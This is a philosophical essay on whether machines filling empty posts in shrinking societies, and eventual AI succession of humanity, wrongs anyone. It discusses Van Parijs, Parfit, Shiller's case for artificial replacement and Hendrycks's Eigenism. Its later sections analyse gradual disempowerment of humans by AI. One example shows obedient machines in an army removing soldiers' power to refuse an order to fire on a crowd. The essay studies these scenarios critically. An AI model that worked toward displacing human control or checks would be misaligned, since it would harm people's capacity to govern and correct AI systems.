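Locke and Nozick wrote about things that nobody yet owned. An employer could reply that a vacancy is different, because the employer created the post and pays for it, so nobody else can have a claim to it. But the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) and *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that jobs are assets when they are scarce, and that everyone has an equal claim to their value.

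Suppose the clerk's post pays 3 million yen a year. Ten people want it and could do it equally well, and if they had to bid against each other, the winner would accept 2.2 million. The clerk then receives 800,000 yen a year more than it takes to fill the post, because she was lucky enough to get it. Economists call this extra amount a rent. In a perfect market, competition would eliminate the rent, but real employers often pay more than the lowest wage workers would accept, because the law requires it or because well-paid staff work harder and stay longer. Van Parijs thinks that none of the ten has a better claim to the rent than the others. He would tax such rents and share them equally, as part of a basic income that everyone receives whether they work or not.

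If a machine takes the post at a cost of 1 million yen, the town hall saves 2 million a year, including the 800,000 of rent. On Van Parijs's reasoning, the school-leaver has no right to the post itself, so the town hall may use the machine. But she and the other nine each had an equal claim to the rent, worth 80,000 yen a year. They keep that claim when a machine replaces the clerk, since the machine can have no better claim than theirs. The town hall or the public therefore owes something to the people who wanted the post.

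The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about the night shift. If nobody would take the shift on reasonable terms, nobody would bid for it, so it carries no rent. When a machine fills it, there is no disappointed applicant who is owed a share of rent. Van Parijs's account therefore separates truly empty posts from wanted ones more clearly than any vacancy statistic does, and it explains why the difference matters.

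The account has a problem if machines become common. Once every town hall uses software, the clerical posts that pay 3 million yen no longer exist, and neither does the rent that a government might have taxed. The machine is then the scarce and valuable asset. Van Parijs also counts inherited wealth among the assets that people should share, and one could extend this to machines, which depend on knowledge that earlier generations built up and on text that millions of people wrote. But a tax that took the whole return on machines would discourage people from building and improving them. Van Parijs allows for this by aiming at the highest basic income that a society can sustain.

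Critics of Van Parijs usually object on behalf of people who work. It seems unfair for someone who surfs all day to live off taxes on other people's labour, even if he is technically giving up his share of a job. This objection is much weaker when a machine does the work, because nobody has to work longer to support the surfer.

Van Parijs's argument also bears on attrition. Suppose the bank's 1,000 clerks vote unanimously for software in return for a guarantee that none of them will lose their job. Each clerk can give up her own claims, but not those of the young people who would have applied when she retired, and who had no vote. Those young people may still have a justified complaint against the bank, even though it never hired them.

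Young people can reasonably claim a chance as good as the one their elders had, though they may find it in quite different work. A stronger claim would be that the clerks hold their jobs in trust for the next generation and have no right to sell them. Taken literally, that principle would have kept lamplighters at work long after the streets had electric light, which would hardly have helped their grandchildren. The bank and the clerks could respect young people's claim to an equal chance by putting part of the savings into training and new posts rather than dividing everything between themselves.

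The same claim protects someone who comes to want the night shift years after a machine filled it. If the home won't consider her because its contract for the machine runs for another thirty years, she has a complaint about the contract, even though no one lost anything when the machine started.

### The people who need the work done

The residents of the care home also have a stake in the night shift. If it stays unfilled, an old man who needs the toilet at three in the morning may fall on the way or lie in a wet bed until the day staff arrive. Leaving the place empty can wrong him, particularly if the home has taken his money and promised to look after him.

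In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that we should judge a rule by the strongest objection any one person has to it, not by adding up many small ones. A carer can object that the machine leaves her earning 100 yen an hour less than she might have, while the old man can object that without it nobody comes. His objection is plainly stronger, even if there are a thousand carers and only one of him. If machines really are the only way to provide his care, no carer can reasonably insist that the shift stay empty to keep her wages up.

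AI may not be the only way to fill the posts, since the town could pay people more. Filling the same 50 posts with people would require pay of 1,900 yen an hour. If the homes can afford only 1,600, the public would have to pay the other 300 for each post, or 15,000 yen an hour in all. Much of that would go to carers who deserve better pay, so it wouldn't simply be wasted. But in an ageing town, some of the extra carers would leave other work that old people depend on. A town with both the money and the people should seriously consider raising pay, but a town without both can't offer the old man this alternative.

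Carers may want the machine too. Without it, 40 people do the work that 60 used to do, so each does 50% more if the number of residents hasn't changed. In the fourteenth century, by contrast, a landlord who was short of workers could leave a field unsown, and Jedwab and colleagues report that the English took many more days off. By the middle of the fifteenth century there were about 40 holidays a year that did not fall on a Sunday, up from between 20 and 27 before the plague. Some historians suspect that labourers couldn't find steady work, but nobody had to do two people's jobs. In a care home the residents still need turning however few carers there are, so a shortage leaves carers exhausted as well as better paid. A carer in her sixties with a bad back might gladly give up 100 yen an hour for a machine that does the lifting.

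The carers who would rather have had the money can still ask for some of it. In the example, the machine saves the homes 100 yen an hour on each of the 40 posts they would have filled anyway, and each of the ten extra posts is worth about 50 yen an hour more to them than it costs, so they gain about 4,500 yen an hour in total. The 35 remaining carers lose 100 yen an hour each, and the five who no longer work nights lose about 50 yen each, for a total of about 3,750. The homes, or the public that pays their fees, could compensate the carers in full and still be better off, and the old man would keep his night-time help. If they refuse without a good reason, such as a more urgent use for the money, the carers can fairly complain about how the homes divided the gain, but that complaint doesn't justify demanding that the machine be switched off.

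## People who are never born and wrongs without a victim

Every complaint so far has come from someone who is alive now or will be alive while a machine holds the post. But many posts in a shrinking country are empty because the people who might have filled them were never born. The never-born premise is that these people will never exist, so nobody can wrong them. The no-victim premise is that an act that wrongs no one is not wrong. If both are true, then once living people have consented or been compensated, nobody is left to object to the machines, however few humans remain.

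### "Unborn" and "never-to-be-born"

Kelly says that bots replace never-to-be-born people, not unborn ones. Which group a possible child belongs to depends partly on what living people decide. Kelly claims in The Technium that no country has ever raised its birth rate above replacement after falling below it. Kazakhstan is an exception, since its fertility rate fell below two in the late 1990s and was above three by 2020. More importantly, a policy can add people without bringing fertility near replacement. In a country with 600,000 births a year and a fertility rate of 1.2, cheaper housing that raised the rate to 1.3 would add about 50,000 births a year. Kelly could still say that the policy had failed to reverse the decline, but after twenty years there would be about a million people who would not otherwise have existed. If the government spent the money on care robots instead, those million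 people would never be born, and the robots would have more vacant jobs to fill.

As stated, the never-born premise requires that the missing people were never going to exist, whatever anyone did about AI. That is false for some of them, but they still have no complaint. If the government chooses robots, the million never exist and so can't object. If it chooses housing, they exist and have nothing to object to. So the premise needs only the simpler claim that a person who never exists can't have a complaint.

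Kelly's line separates people who will exist from people who won't, and the girl born in 2040 will be able to complain. But the government can't use that line to justify choosing robots, because its choice determines whether the million children will exist.

### Who exists depends on what people do

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a closely related puzzle that he called the non-identity problem. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Anything that changes when couples meet or conceive therefore changes who is born, and the effects spread with each generation. Parfit asked how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways or cars. AI will probably change where people work and whom they meet, so a century from now nearly everyone alive may owe their existence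 to it.

A successionist could also use this argument to answer complaints from people who will exist. A woman born in 2060 might want to be a town clerk and find that machines have held all the clerical posts for thirty years. If she blamed the officials who installed the machines, they could answer that without the machines her parents would never have met, and some other woman would have had the job. If her life is worth living, the officials haven't made her worse off.

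This answer proves less than it seems to. If the town hall rejects her application in 2082, she already exists and can object like anyone else. She may even be able to object to the original decision. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for a fee, to have a child and hand him over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract and may find his life worth living, but he surely has a complaint against his parents, because everyone has a claim not to be a slave. Similarly, if citizens have a claim to a say in how their town is run, officials who permanently sign it away are wronging a woman born later, even if she would not exist had they decided otherwise. Her case is weaker if she objects only that she is poorer than someone else would have been.

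The non-identity problem is a more serious challenge to the no-victim premise. Parfit describes a society that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up raises living standards for about two centuries, after which people's lives are much worse, though still worth living. The two policies lead different couples to have different children, so the people who live in the depleted world would not have existed under conservation. The society has made none of them worse off, and we can suppose that it has violated nobody's rights. Most people still think it acts wrongly, and if they are right, an act can be wrong without wronging anyone.

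A defender of the no-victim premise can deny that depletion is wrong, but few people will find that easy to accept. A better reply is that Parfit's society leaves people living badly, while a peaceful extinction leaves nobody alive. We might have a duty to ensure that whoever comes after us lives well without having a duty to ensure that anyone comes after us.

### Making people happy and making happy people

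Most people's views about having children fit that reply. They think a child's prospect of unrelieved misery is a strong reason not to have it, but hardly any think a couple is obliged to have a child just because it would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson, who defended it in the 1960s and 1970s, wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He concluded that humanity has no duty to continue if everyone freely stops having children.

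The asymmetry is easy to explain in terms of complaints. A miserable child exists and can complain, while a child who would have been happy but was never conceived cannot. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the asymmetry, compares having a child to making a promise. You shouldn't make a promise that you will break, but the fact that you would keep a promise is no reason to make it.

A successionist can use the asymmetry to excuse a generation that has no children. But if AIs can be happy or miserable, the asymmetry also applies to creating them. Their happiness would be no reason to create them, while the risk of their misery would be a strong reason not to. A company that fills a million empty posts with conscious AIs would need to justify that risk by what the AIs do for people who already exist.

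The asymmetry is hard to extend from what people should do to which outcomes are better. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, discuss an argument by John Broome, who noted that when we judge a road safety scheme, we count the people it saves and ignore all their descendants. This suggests that we regard extra people as neither good nor bad. Beard and Kaczmarek think we may ignore the descendants because we know so little about them. They also point out that some of those descendants will be miserable, and under the asymmetry, misery counts. If we count miserable lives and treat happy ones as neutral, then another generation exactly like ours would make the world worse, because its happy lives would not offset its miserable ones. Anyone who used this reasoning to excuse extinction would therefore have to recommend it.

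### Dying out without wronging anyone

Writers on human extinction distinguish the process of dying out from the state of having died out, much as a person can fear dying but not being dead. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out harms people, for example through suffering or early death. On a further-loss view, humanity's absence afterwards is also a loss, so extinction could be a disaster even if nobody suffered. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, though nearly all of them condemn killing people to achieve this.

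Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends the equivalence view about wrongness in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them in other ways. Like Scanlon, she judges an act by whether someone could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. She argues that only the harms to existing people can count, because a person who is never created bears no burden from the principle that permits not creating them.

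Beard and Kaczmarek disagree with Finneron-Burns about burdens. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that a good life can be good for the person who lives it even if it isn't better for her than never existing. If we don't create someone, we impose no burden on her, but we fail to do something that would have been good for her, and they think this could give her a claim. Finneron-Burns objects that almost any act could then be wrong, since even everyday choices prevent some people from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that possible people's claims might be real but weaker than those of actual people.

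That reply answers the objection, but it leaves possible people with little protection. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time. A woman who doesn't want a child has a strong objection to a rule that she must have one, while the child she might have had has only a weak objection to a rule that lets her choose. The same comparison applies to every other couple, so the view would allow humanity to die out. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that they can't force a contractualist to change her mind. The never-born premise is therefore fairly defensible, at least for people who believe that wrongness depends on individual complaints.

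In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is missing out. A person who never exists therefore avoids pain and loses nothing, and Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. He wants humanity to die out, but only through people having no children, which he calls dying-extinction, and not through anyone ending lives early, which he calls killing-extinction. He also worries that the last generation would suffer badly with nobody younger to look after them, and considers whether people might be justified in having a few children to make the decline more gradual.

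Care robots could solve that problem by looking after the last people, and Benatar would have good reason to welcome them. But by his reasoning, creating a conscious machine would be as harmful as having a child. He could accept machines that feel nothing and switch off after the last person dies, but he could not want a flourishing AI civilisation, so his view supports human extinction but not AI succession.

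### Happiness and achievement without humans

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought one person's celibacy was harmless when others would have plenty of children. But he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness that would never exist. If he was right, an act can be wrong without a victim, since no particular person loses that happiness. But AI successors could meet his objection if they were conscious and happy, because he judged outcomes from what he called the point of view of the universe, from which it doesn't matter who is happy.

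Parfit also thought extinction uniquely bad. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would say the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could eventually rebuild, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old on a planet that may stay habitable for another billion years. He added that someone who cares little about the total amount of happiness could agree. Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’* that Parfit thought such a person might care about science, art and moral progress, whose highest achievements would probably come later.

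AI successors could achieve some of this. They could prove theorems, and they might finish a scientific theory on our behalf or compose music worth hearing. But if there were no people left, they could not cure the last human diseases, create a just society for people, or finish reconciling two human nations. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that extinction would leave important business undone, and treats that as a separate loss from the loss of happiness.

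Some philosophers would not call replacement by AI a loss to humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life originating on Earth, and that Toby Ord would extend the word to any new moral agents we create. By these definitions, humanity could continue for a billion years after the last human died. She rejects them and holds that humanity consists of human beings who reason, have a culture and flourish, so it would end if AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She says that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than extinction.

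Her reason is that many people care that human beings do these things, not only that the things get done. She suggests applying a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the cosmos it might not matter who writes the symphonies, but it may matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. A critic can reply that people have also felt kinship with their own race and thought less of others. But favouring your own family doesn't make you a bigot as long as you respect other families' rights, and someone can likewise want humanity to continue without denying that AIs have rights too.

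### Projects that need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the human race has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks that many people would still lose interest in what they do. A cancer researcher may not expect a cure in her lifetime and may be working for patients who will live after her. Teaching a craft or improving a town's government also has less point if nobody will inherit the results. He concludes that the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than we usually notice.

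The loss Scheffler describes has victims, because living people suffer it, so even Finneron-Burns could count it. AI successors would prevent only part of it. They could carry on a mathematician's work, but a cancer researcher's work would lose its purpose, because AIs don't get cancer. A potter who teaches an AI her glazes might feel that her tradition would continue, or that she had only preserved a record of it. Nobody knows how most people would feel, and those who grow up with AI companions may feel differently from their grandparents.

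Even if people lose the point of their work, it is unclear whom they could blame. A cancer researcher can't demand that strangers have children to give her work a purpose. She would have a better complaint against a company or government that deliberately encouraged childlessness. In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He argues that impartial reasons are likely to favour ending it sooner at some point. If so, the last generations may face a painful conflict between what they love and what would be best overall.

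People who are already dead may also have a claim. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity. They compare this wrong to one done by Jeff, who needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger, donates part of his own, which shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his donation.

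In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replies that if I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping that they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen, they haven't betrayed my trust, because they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that a sacrifice can give its beneficiaries a reason to make good use of it without any agreement. On this view, the neighbours need a good excuse for buying the kitchen, though they may have one. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the original one, which limits what we owe the dead. A soldier who died for his country can't oblige his great-granddaughter to spend twenty years raising a child she doesn't want.

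Kaczmarek and Beard's answer also allows for AI successors, because they say that beneficiaries must respond to the moral reasons a sacrifice creates, not to the dead person's wishes. The people who worked to eradicate smallpox surely had human children in mind. But if AI successors could make better use of other sacrifices, such as those that preserved libraries through wars, then using the libraries to educate AIs might honour the dead better than letting the books rot.

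### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism*, G. A. Cohen argued that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something more valuable. Creating better successors would not satisfy that reason. Suppose a builder offers to demolish a town's old temple and put up a finer one. If the townspeople cared only about how much beauty there was, they would have no reason to hesitate. Cohen thought it reasonable to value this particular temple, and not just its beauty. He did not think the reason absolute, so a good enough replacement could sometimes outweigh it.

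If humanity is like the temple, no AI can take its place, however wise or happy. But a temple can stand for centuries, while humanity continues only through new people. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if young trees replace the old ones. It is hard to say how many people Cohen's reason requires, just as it is hard to say how many trees make a forest. A few thousand people in a comfortable reserve would keep the species alive, but most of its languages, cities and customs would be lost.

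Frick's position is similar. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake. He mentions our capacity for language and reason, our response to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. Something can have final value without our needing more of it, so Frick can deny that we should create as many happy people as possible. He wants humanity to survive and flourish, not merely to grow larger or last longer.

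An AI might have every capacity on Frick's list, so if those capacities are what matter, AI successors could satisfy him. But he also imagines a world in which each generation vanishes before the next begins, so that nobody knows of any earlier people. The species survives, but it loses its traditions and the bond between parent and child. This suggests that he values a continuous shared life as well as the capacities. AIs that learned from human books and grew up among human families would preserve much more of that life than AIs that only took over our buildings. Frick's account doesn't settle whether they would preserve enough.

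### Shiller's case for replacement

Most of these philosophers were not writing about AI. Derek Shiller was. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should bring about our own extinction for the sake of better successors. His argument has five steps:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural minds, including consciousness.
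2. It will be fairly easy to make them without human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations' lives much better, we should make it, even if this changes who is born.
4. Resources are finite, and they would support much better lives if we used them for artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.

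He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should let them take our place. He claims this would be the good and decent thing to do. He doesn't say that refusing would be wrong, and he allows that people may have a right to have natural children.

Shiller assumes the first step, although he calls it reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. If the AIs felt nothing, replacement would leave a world in which nothing was good or bad for anyone. The mistake would also be permanent, because no one would be left to notice it.

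He supports the third step with an example much like Parfit's society. He says it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own profit on the grounds that the people who suffer will owe their existence to our decision. If we shouldn't make the future worse for a small gain, he sees no good reason not to make it better when that takes only a small sacrifice. Most policies both help and harm future people, so if only the harm counted, we would have to reject nearly all of them.

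That argument doesn't establish as much as Shiller needs. Someone can count benefits to whoever will exist, and weigh them against harms, without thinking we should create extra people to benefit. Shiller tries to stay neutral about whether our reason is to create as many people as possible with excellent lives or to ensure that the people who will exist are as well off as possible.

He defends the fourth step by pointing out that human bodies need food, land and a great deal of space. He thinks it would be easier to build new creatures without our faults than to correct ours. Some might object that humans add to the world's diversity, but he replies that AIs could be more diverse still. If the species has value in itself, he says, a "token number" of people in small communities would preserve it. Cohen would presumably object that such a sample of humanity would leave out most of what was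 worth keeping.

The fifth step makes Shiller's proposal peaceful by ruling out force and mass suicide. Extinction could happen through "a gradual petering out of humanity", in which each generation is much smaller than the last. Shiller sees no reason why the last people must be lonely and desperate, as some critics imagine, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. This is a fair answer about loneliness, but it doesn't answer Scheffler, whose researcher has lost the point of her work despite having plenty of company. Shiller's answer also depends on the last people seeing the AIs as their progeny, which they may not.

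### Permission without a reason, and a reason without permission

Shiller's gradual decline looks just like the future Kelly expects, in which people have fewer children and machines take over their work. Shiller's reasons fit badly with the vacancy argument, though it would be natural for a successionist to combine them.

On a person-affecting view, replacement may be permissible if everyone consents, but the only possible reasons to want it are its effects on existing people. The AIs' future happiness is no more a reason to create them than a child's happiness is a reason to conceive it. Once the last human has died, there is no reason on this view to prefer a thriving AI civilisation to an empty planet. Shiller gives an impersonal reason to prefer the AI civilisation. But if it is good that happy AIs will exist, it is presumably also good that happy humans will exist. The absence of future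 human children then counts as a loss, even if those children were never going to be born.

Shiller's best reply is to admit the loss and say that the AIs more than make up for it. Suppose the world can support 100 lives, and each human life has a value of 50 and each AI life a value of 80.

| Situation | Humans | AIs | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans use everything | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human numbers fall | 40 | 0 | 2,000 |
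| AIs use what is left over | 40 | 60 | 6,800 |
| AIs replace everyone | 0 | 100 | 8,000 |

Each human who is never born is a loss of 50, and the AI that takes their place is a gain of 80. But if there were only a 60 per cent chance that the AIs were conscious, an AI life would have an expected value of 48, less than the 50 lost, so replacement would be worse in expectation.

The table also shows how little the empty places contribute to Shiller's case. When human numbers fall to 40, AIs can use the remaining resources without taking anything from anyone, and the total rises from 2,000 to 6,800. To reach 8,000, the last 40 humans have to go without successors so that AIs can have their share. AIs and humans are then competing for resources, even if the humans step aside willingly. Without competition, extinction has no advantage. If there were resources for 200 lives and only 100 AIs available,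 keeping 100 humans as well would raise the total from 8,000 to 13,000. A successionist who says that there is plenty of room for AI because people are disappearing therefore can't use Shiller's reason for letting them disappear.

Shiller could instead adopt his other suggestion, that we should make sure whoever will exist is as well off as possible. On that view, the humans who are never born don't count as a loss. If a couple will have either a human child or an artificial one, the suggestion gives them a reason to choose the one with the better life. But if they were never going to have a human child, they are choosing between an AI and nobody, and the suggestion gives them no reason to create anyone. It therefore supports creating an AI only where a human would otherwise have existed, and the vacancy argument doesn't apply in those cases.

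In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) tries to stop this kind of reasoning from leading to replacement. He warns that utilitarians could favour replacing humans with AIs that are cheaper and easier to keep happy, and that this could happen without violence as economic forces gradually reduce human influence. He proposes that a community should weight each being's well-being, *w*, by how connected that being is to the community's own pattern of history and relationships, *c*, and add up *c* × *w*. When many beings share the same part of that pattern, they divide the credit for it, so a trillion identical AIs would add very little and couldn't outweigh humans by number alone.

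This blocks replacement by a large number of strangers, but not by a smaller number of happy heirs. In the simplest version of his formula, the weights add up to one as long as somebody carries every part of the pattern, so the total is a weighted average of well-being. If humans have a well-being of 50, the total is 50. If AIs with a well-being of 80 carried on the whole pattern, the total would be 80, and it would still be higher than 50 if they preserved more than five eighths of the pattern. Hendrycks insists that the community should protect living people, who carry their own patterns best. But in a gradual decline, living people die of old age without anyone harming them, and the AIs they brought up remember them.

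A successionist could also combine Shiller's reasons with the vacancy argument by saying that impersonal value makes outcomes better or worse, but an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. Peaceful replacement would then be good because the AIs flourish, and permissible because it has no victim. This position is consistent, but it implies that Parfit's society does nothing wrong when it ruins the future for its own comfort. Shiller can't accept it, because his argument starts from the claim that heating the planet for profit is wrong even if everyone who suffers owes their existence to that choice.

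## From single jobs to a whole society

The composition premise is that what is true of filling each role is also true of filling all of them together. Even if the other five premises were true of one night shift in one care home, a successionist would still need this one to draw a conclusion about a world in which machines hold every post. Reasoning from the parts to the whole works for some properties but not others. A wall of red bricks is red, but a wall of bricks that are each light enough to lift may be too heavy for anyone to lift.

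### Three generations without a dismissal

At a total fertility rate of 0.8, close to South Korea's in recent years, each generation is about 38 per cent the size of the one before (0.8 / 2.1). Suppose a country keeps the same number of roles, people hold all of them today, and a machine takes one only when its holder retires and no young person follows. After *n* generations at a fertility rate of *F*, machines hold a share of

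1 − (*F* / 2.1)ⁿ.

| Generation | Workers at 0.8 | Machines' share at 0.8 | Workers at 1.5 | Machines' share at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| First | 38 | 62% | 71 | 29% |
| Second | 15 | 85% | 51 | 49% |
| Third | 6 | 94% | 36 | 64% |

If mothers give birth at 30, the country with a fertility rate of 0.8 reaches 94 per cent in about ninety years without dismissing anyone. The country with a rate of 1.5 takes about 260 years.

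Both calculations assume that the economy stays the same size while the population shrinks. In Japan's projections, the choice of which posts to keep already matters more than the birth rate, and it matters even more over several generations. If instead the number of roles per resident stays constant, everyone works from 20 to 65, and everyone dies at 85, machines still fill some roles because a shrinking population has fewer workers for each old person. But their share levels off at about 19 per cent with a fertility rate of 0.8, and about 3 per cent with a rate of 1.5, however small the population becomes. Machines therefore reach 94 per cent only if people keep an economy built for a much larger population.

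### Harmless steps and a harmful total

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first each torturer has his own victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

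Parfit thought the torturers were still acting wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He also suggested that an effect can matter even when it is too small for anyone to notice. Either answer shows that a series of harmless steps can add up to harm.

The torturers know what the others are doing and want the result. By contrast, a manager who buys one machine in 2026 to fill an empty post doesn't intend what thousands of employers will have done by 2116, and can't foresee much of it, so she is hardly to blame for the total. But to save the composition premise, a successionist has to show that nobody has a justified complaint about the total, which is a much stronger claim. A woman in the third generation could complain about the governments that saw the total growing and set no limit. Since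 she exists, the never-born premise doesn't rule out her complaint.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and officials

The torturers' victims suffer pain, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose influence as machines fill one post after another. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has a reason to keep everyone else fed, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

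Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a belief that ruined the community holding it usually disappeared with it. But if AIs can pass beliefs on to one another, a creed that persuades people to stop having children could continue to spread after its human believers have died out.

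All of this can happen without any AI seeking power, because each firm or ministry uses whatever works best. The losses reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and opinions.

Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about AI replacing people who have jobs, but the mechanism they describe works just as well when AI fills empty ones. A government has to keep its soldiers' goodwill as long as nothing else can do the fighting. Once machines can, it no longer has to, whether they replaced soldiers or filled posts it couldn't recruit for. The soldiers may even lose more in the second case, because without the machines the shortage would have made them harder to replace and let them demand more, as English labourers did after the plague.

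An army short of recruits is a natural place for machines to fill vacancies, and defence is already on Japan's list. Suppose an army has 100 posts, its commander needs 60 soldiers or machines to obey an order to fire on a crowd, and the machines always obey. Stopping the shooting then takes 41 refusals, which is 41 per cent of the soldiers in an all-human army. If machines fill 30 posts that nobody applied for, it is 59 per cent of the remaining 70 soldiers, and with 50 machines it is 82 per cent. With 60 machines, only 40 soldiers are left, and the shooting goes ahead even if they all refuse. No machine took a soldier's job, but each of the first 59 raised the share of soldiers who had to refuse, and the sixtieth left too few to stop the shooting.

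Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers do. But whoever controls the software could make all 60 machines obey such orders at once, while a general has to persuade human soldiers one by one.

Similarly, a government that relies on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to school them, keep them healthy and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI economy with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can spend that money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. In the country with a fertility rate of 0.8, if every role brought in the same tax, human workers would supply 6 per cent of revenue after three generations. A general strike that would once have bankrupted the government would then be an inconvenience. Oil income doesn't always make a government stop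 listening to its citizens, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. But Norway still taxes its people's work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government barely needs them.

Civil servants are a more mixed case. A clerk at the town hall can question an instruction, delay it, or tell a newspaper. She can also deliberately lose the application of a family she dislikes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI officials might bring less petty corruption and better services. In most years, residents would probably be better off with the software, but they would need the clerk if a mayor ordered the town hall to ignore an election result.

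### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees with much of it but doubts that humans as a whole would lose power, because people who earn no wages can still own shares and machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. The notes conclude that economic power would stay with humans, but only a small number of them.

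One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that ownership depends on a state to enforce it, so people living on dividends would rely more heavily on the state. He cited Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in what happens to it. According to a second reply, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

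Redistribution has the same weakness. A government could tax the machines and pay everyone an income, and Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that this would help. But people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The critic suggests giving everyone a one-time investment fund and letting them spend only the returns, so that they don't need a new payment each year. That would make people less vulnerable to a single budget, though a government could still seize the funds.

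The critic also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power. If AI did what its owners wanted, these leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them and every reason to cooperate. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite such AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. One reply is that the head of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Another is that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich for a century and their AI takes over afterwards.

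One author used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. Another commenter objected that this took a great deal of violence. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. The objection is fair, because the monarchy shows that someone can keep a title without power, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without a struggle.

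A successionist gains little if the critic is right. If a few hundred owners keep control and everyone else loses any real say over their society, humanity has not lost power, but billions of living people have, and they have exactly the complaint that the composition premise is supposed to rule out. The critic also objects that it may be a mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and better motivated than people. That objection would help a successionist more, and Matthew Barnett likewise claims that such a loss of power can be good.

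The critic also expects people to deal with the problem as it appears, since it would develop slowly and visibly. Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, saying that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as the driving force, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt the forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it.

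However, people may resist machines least when the machines fill empty posts. Workers who are replaced know when they lost their jobs, and they have colleagues and perhaps a union to help them object. In the early nineteenth century, English textile workers smashed machines that threatened their trade. When a machine takes an empty post, nobody loses a job, and the people it serves, such as the residents of a care home, will be glad of the help. By the time people notice how much influence they have lost, they may hold fewer of the posts that would let them do anything about it.

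A successionist could reply that people don't need to hold the posts as long as they set the goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some support. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a town that lets machines drive its buses can still decide their routes.

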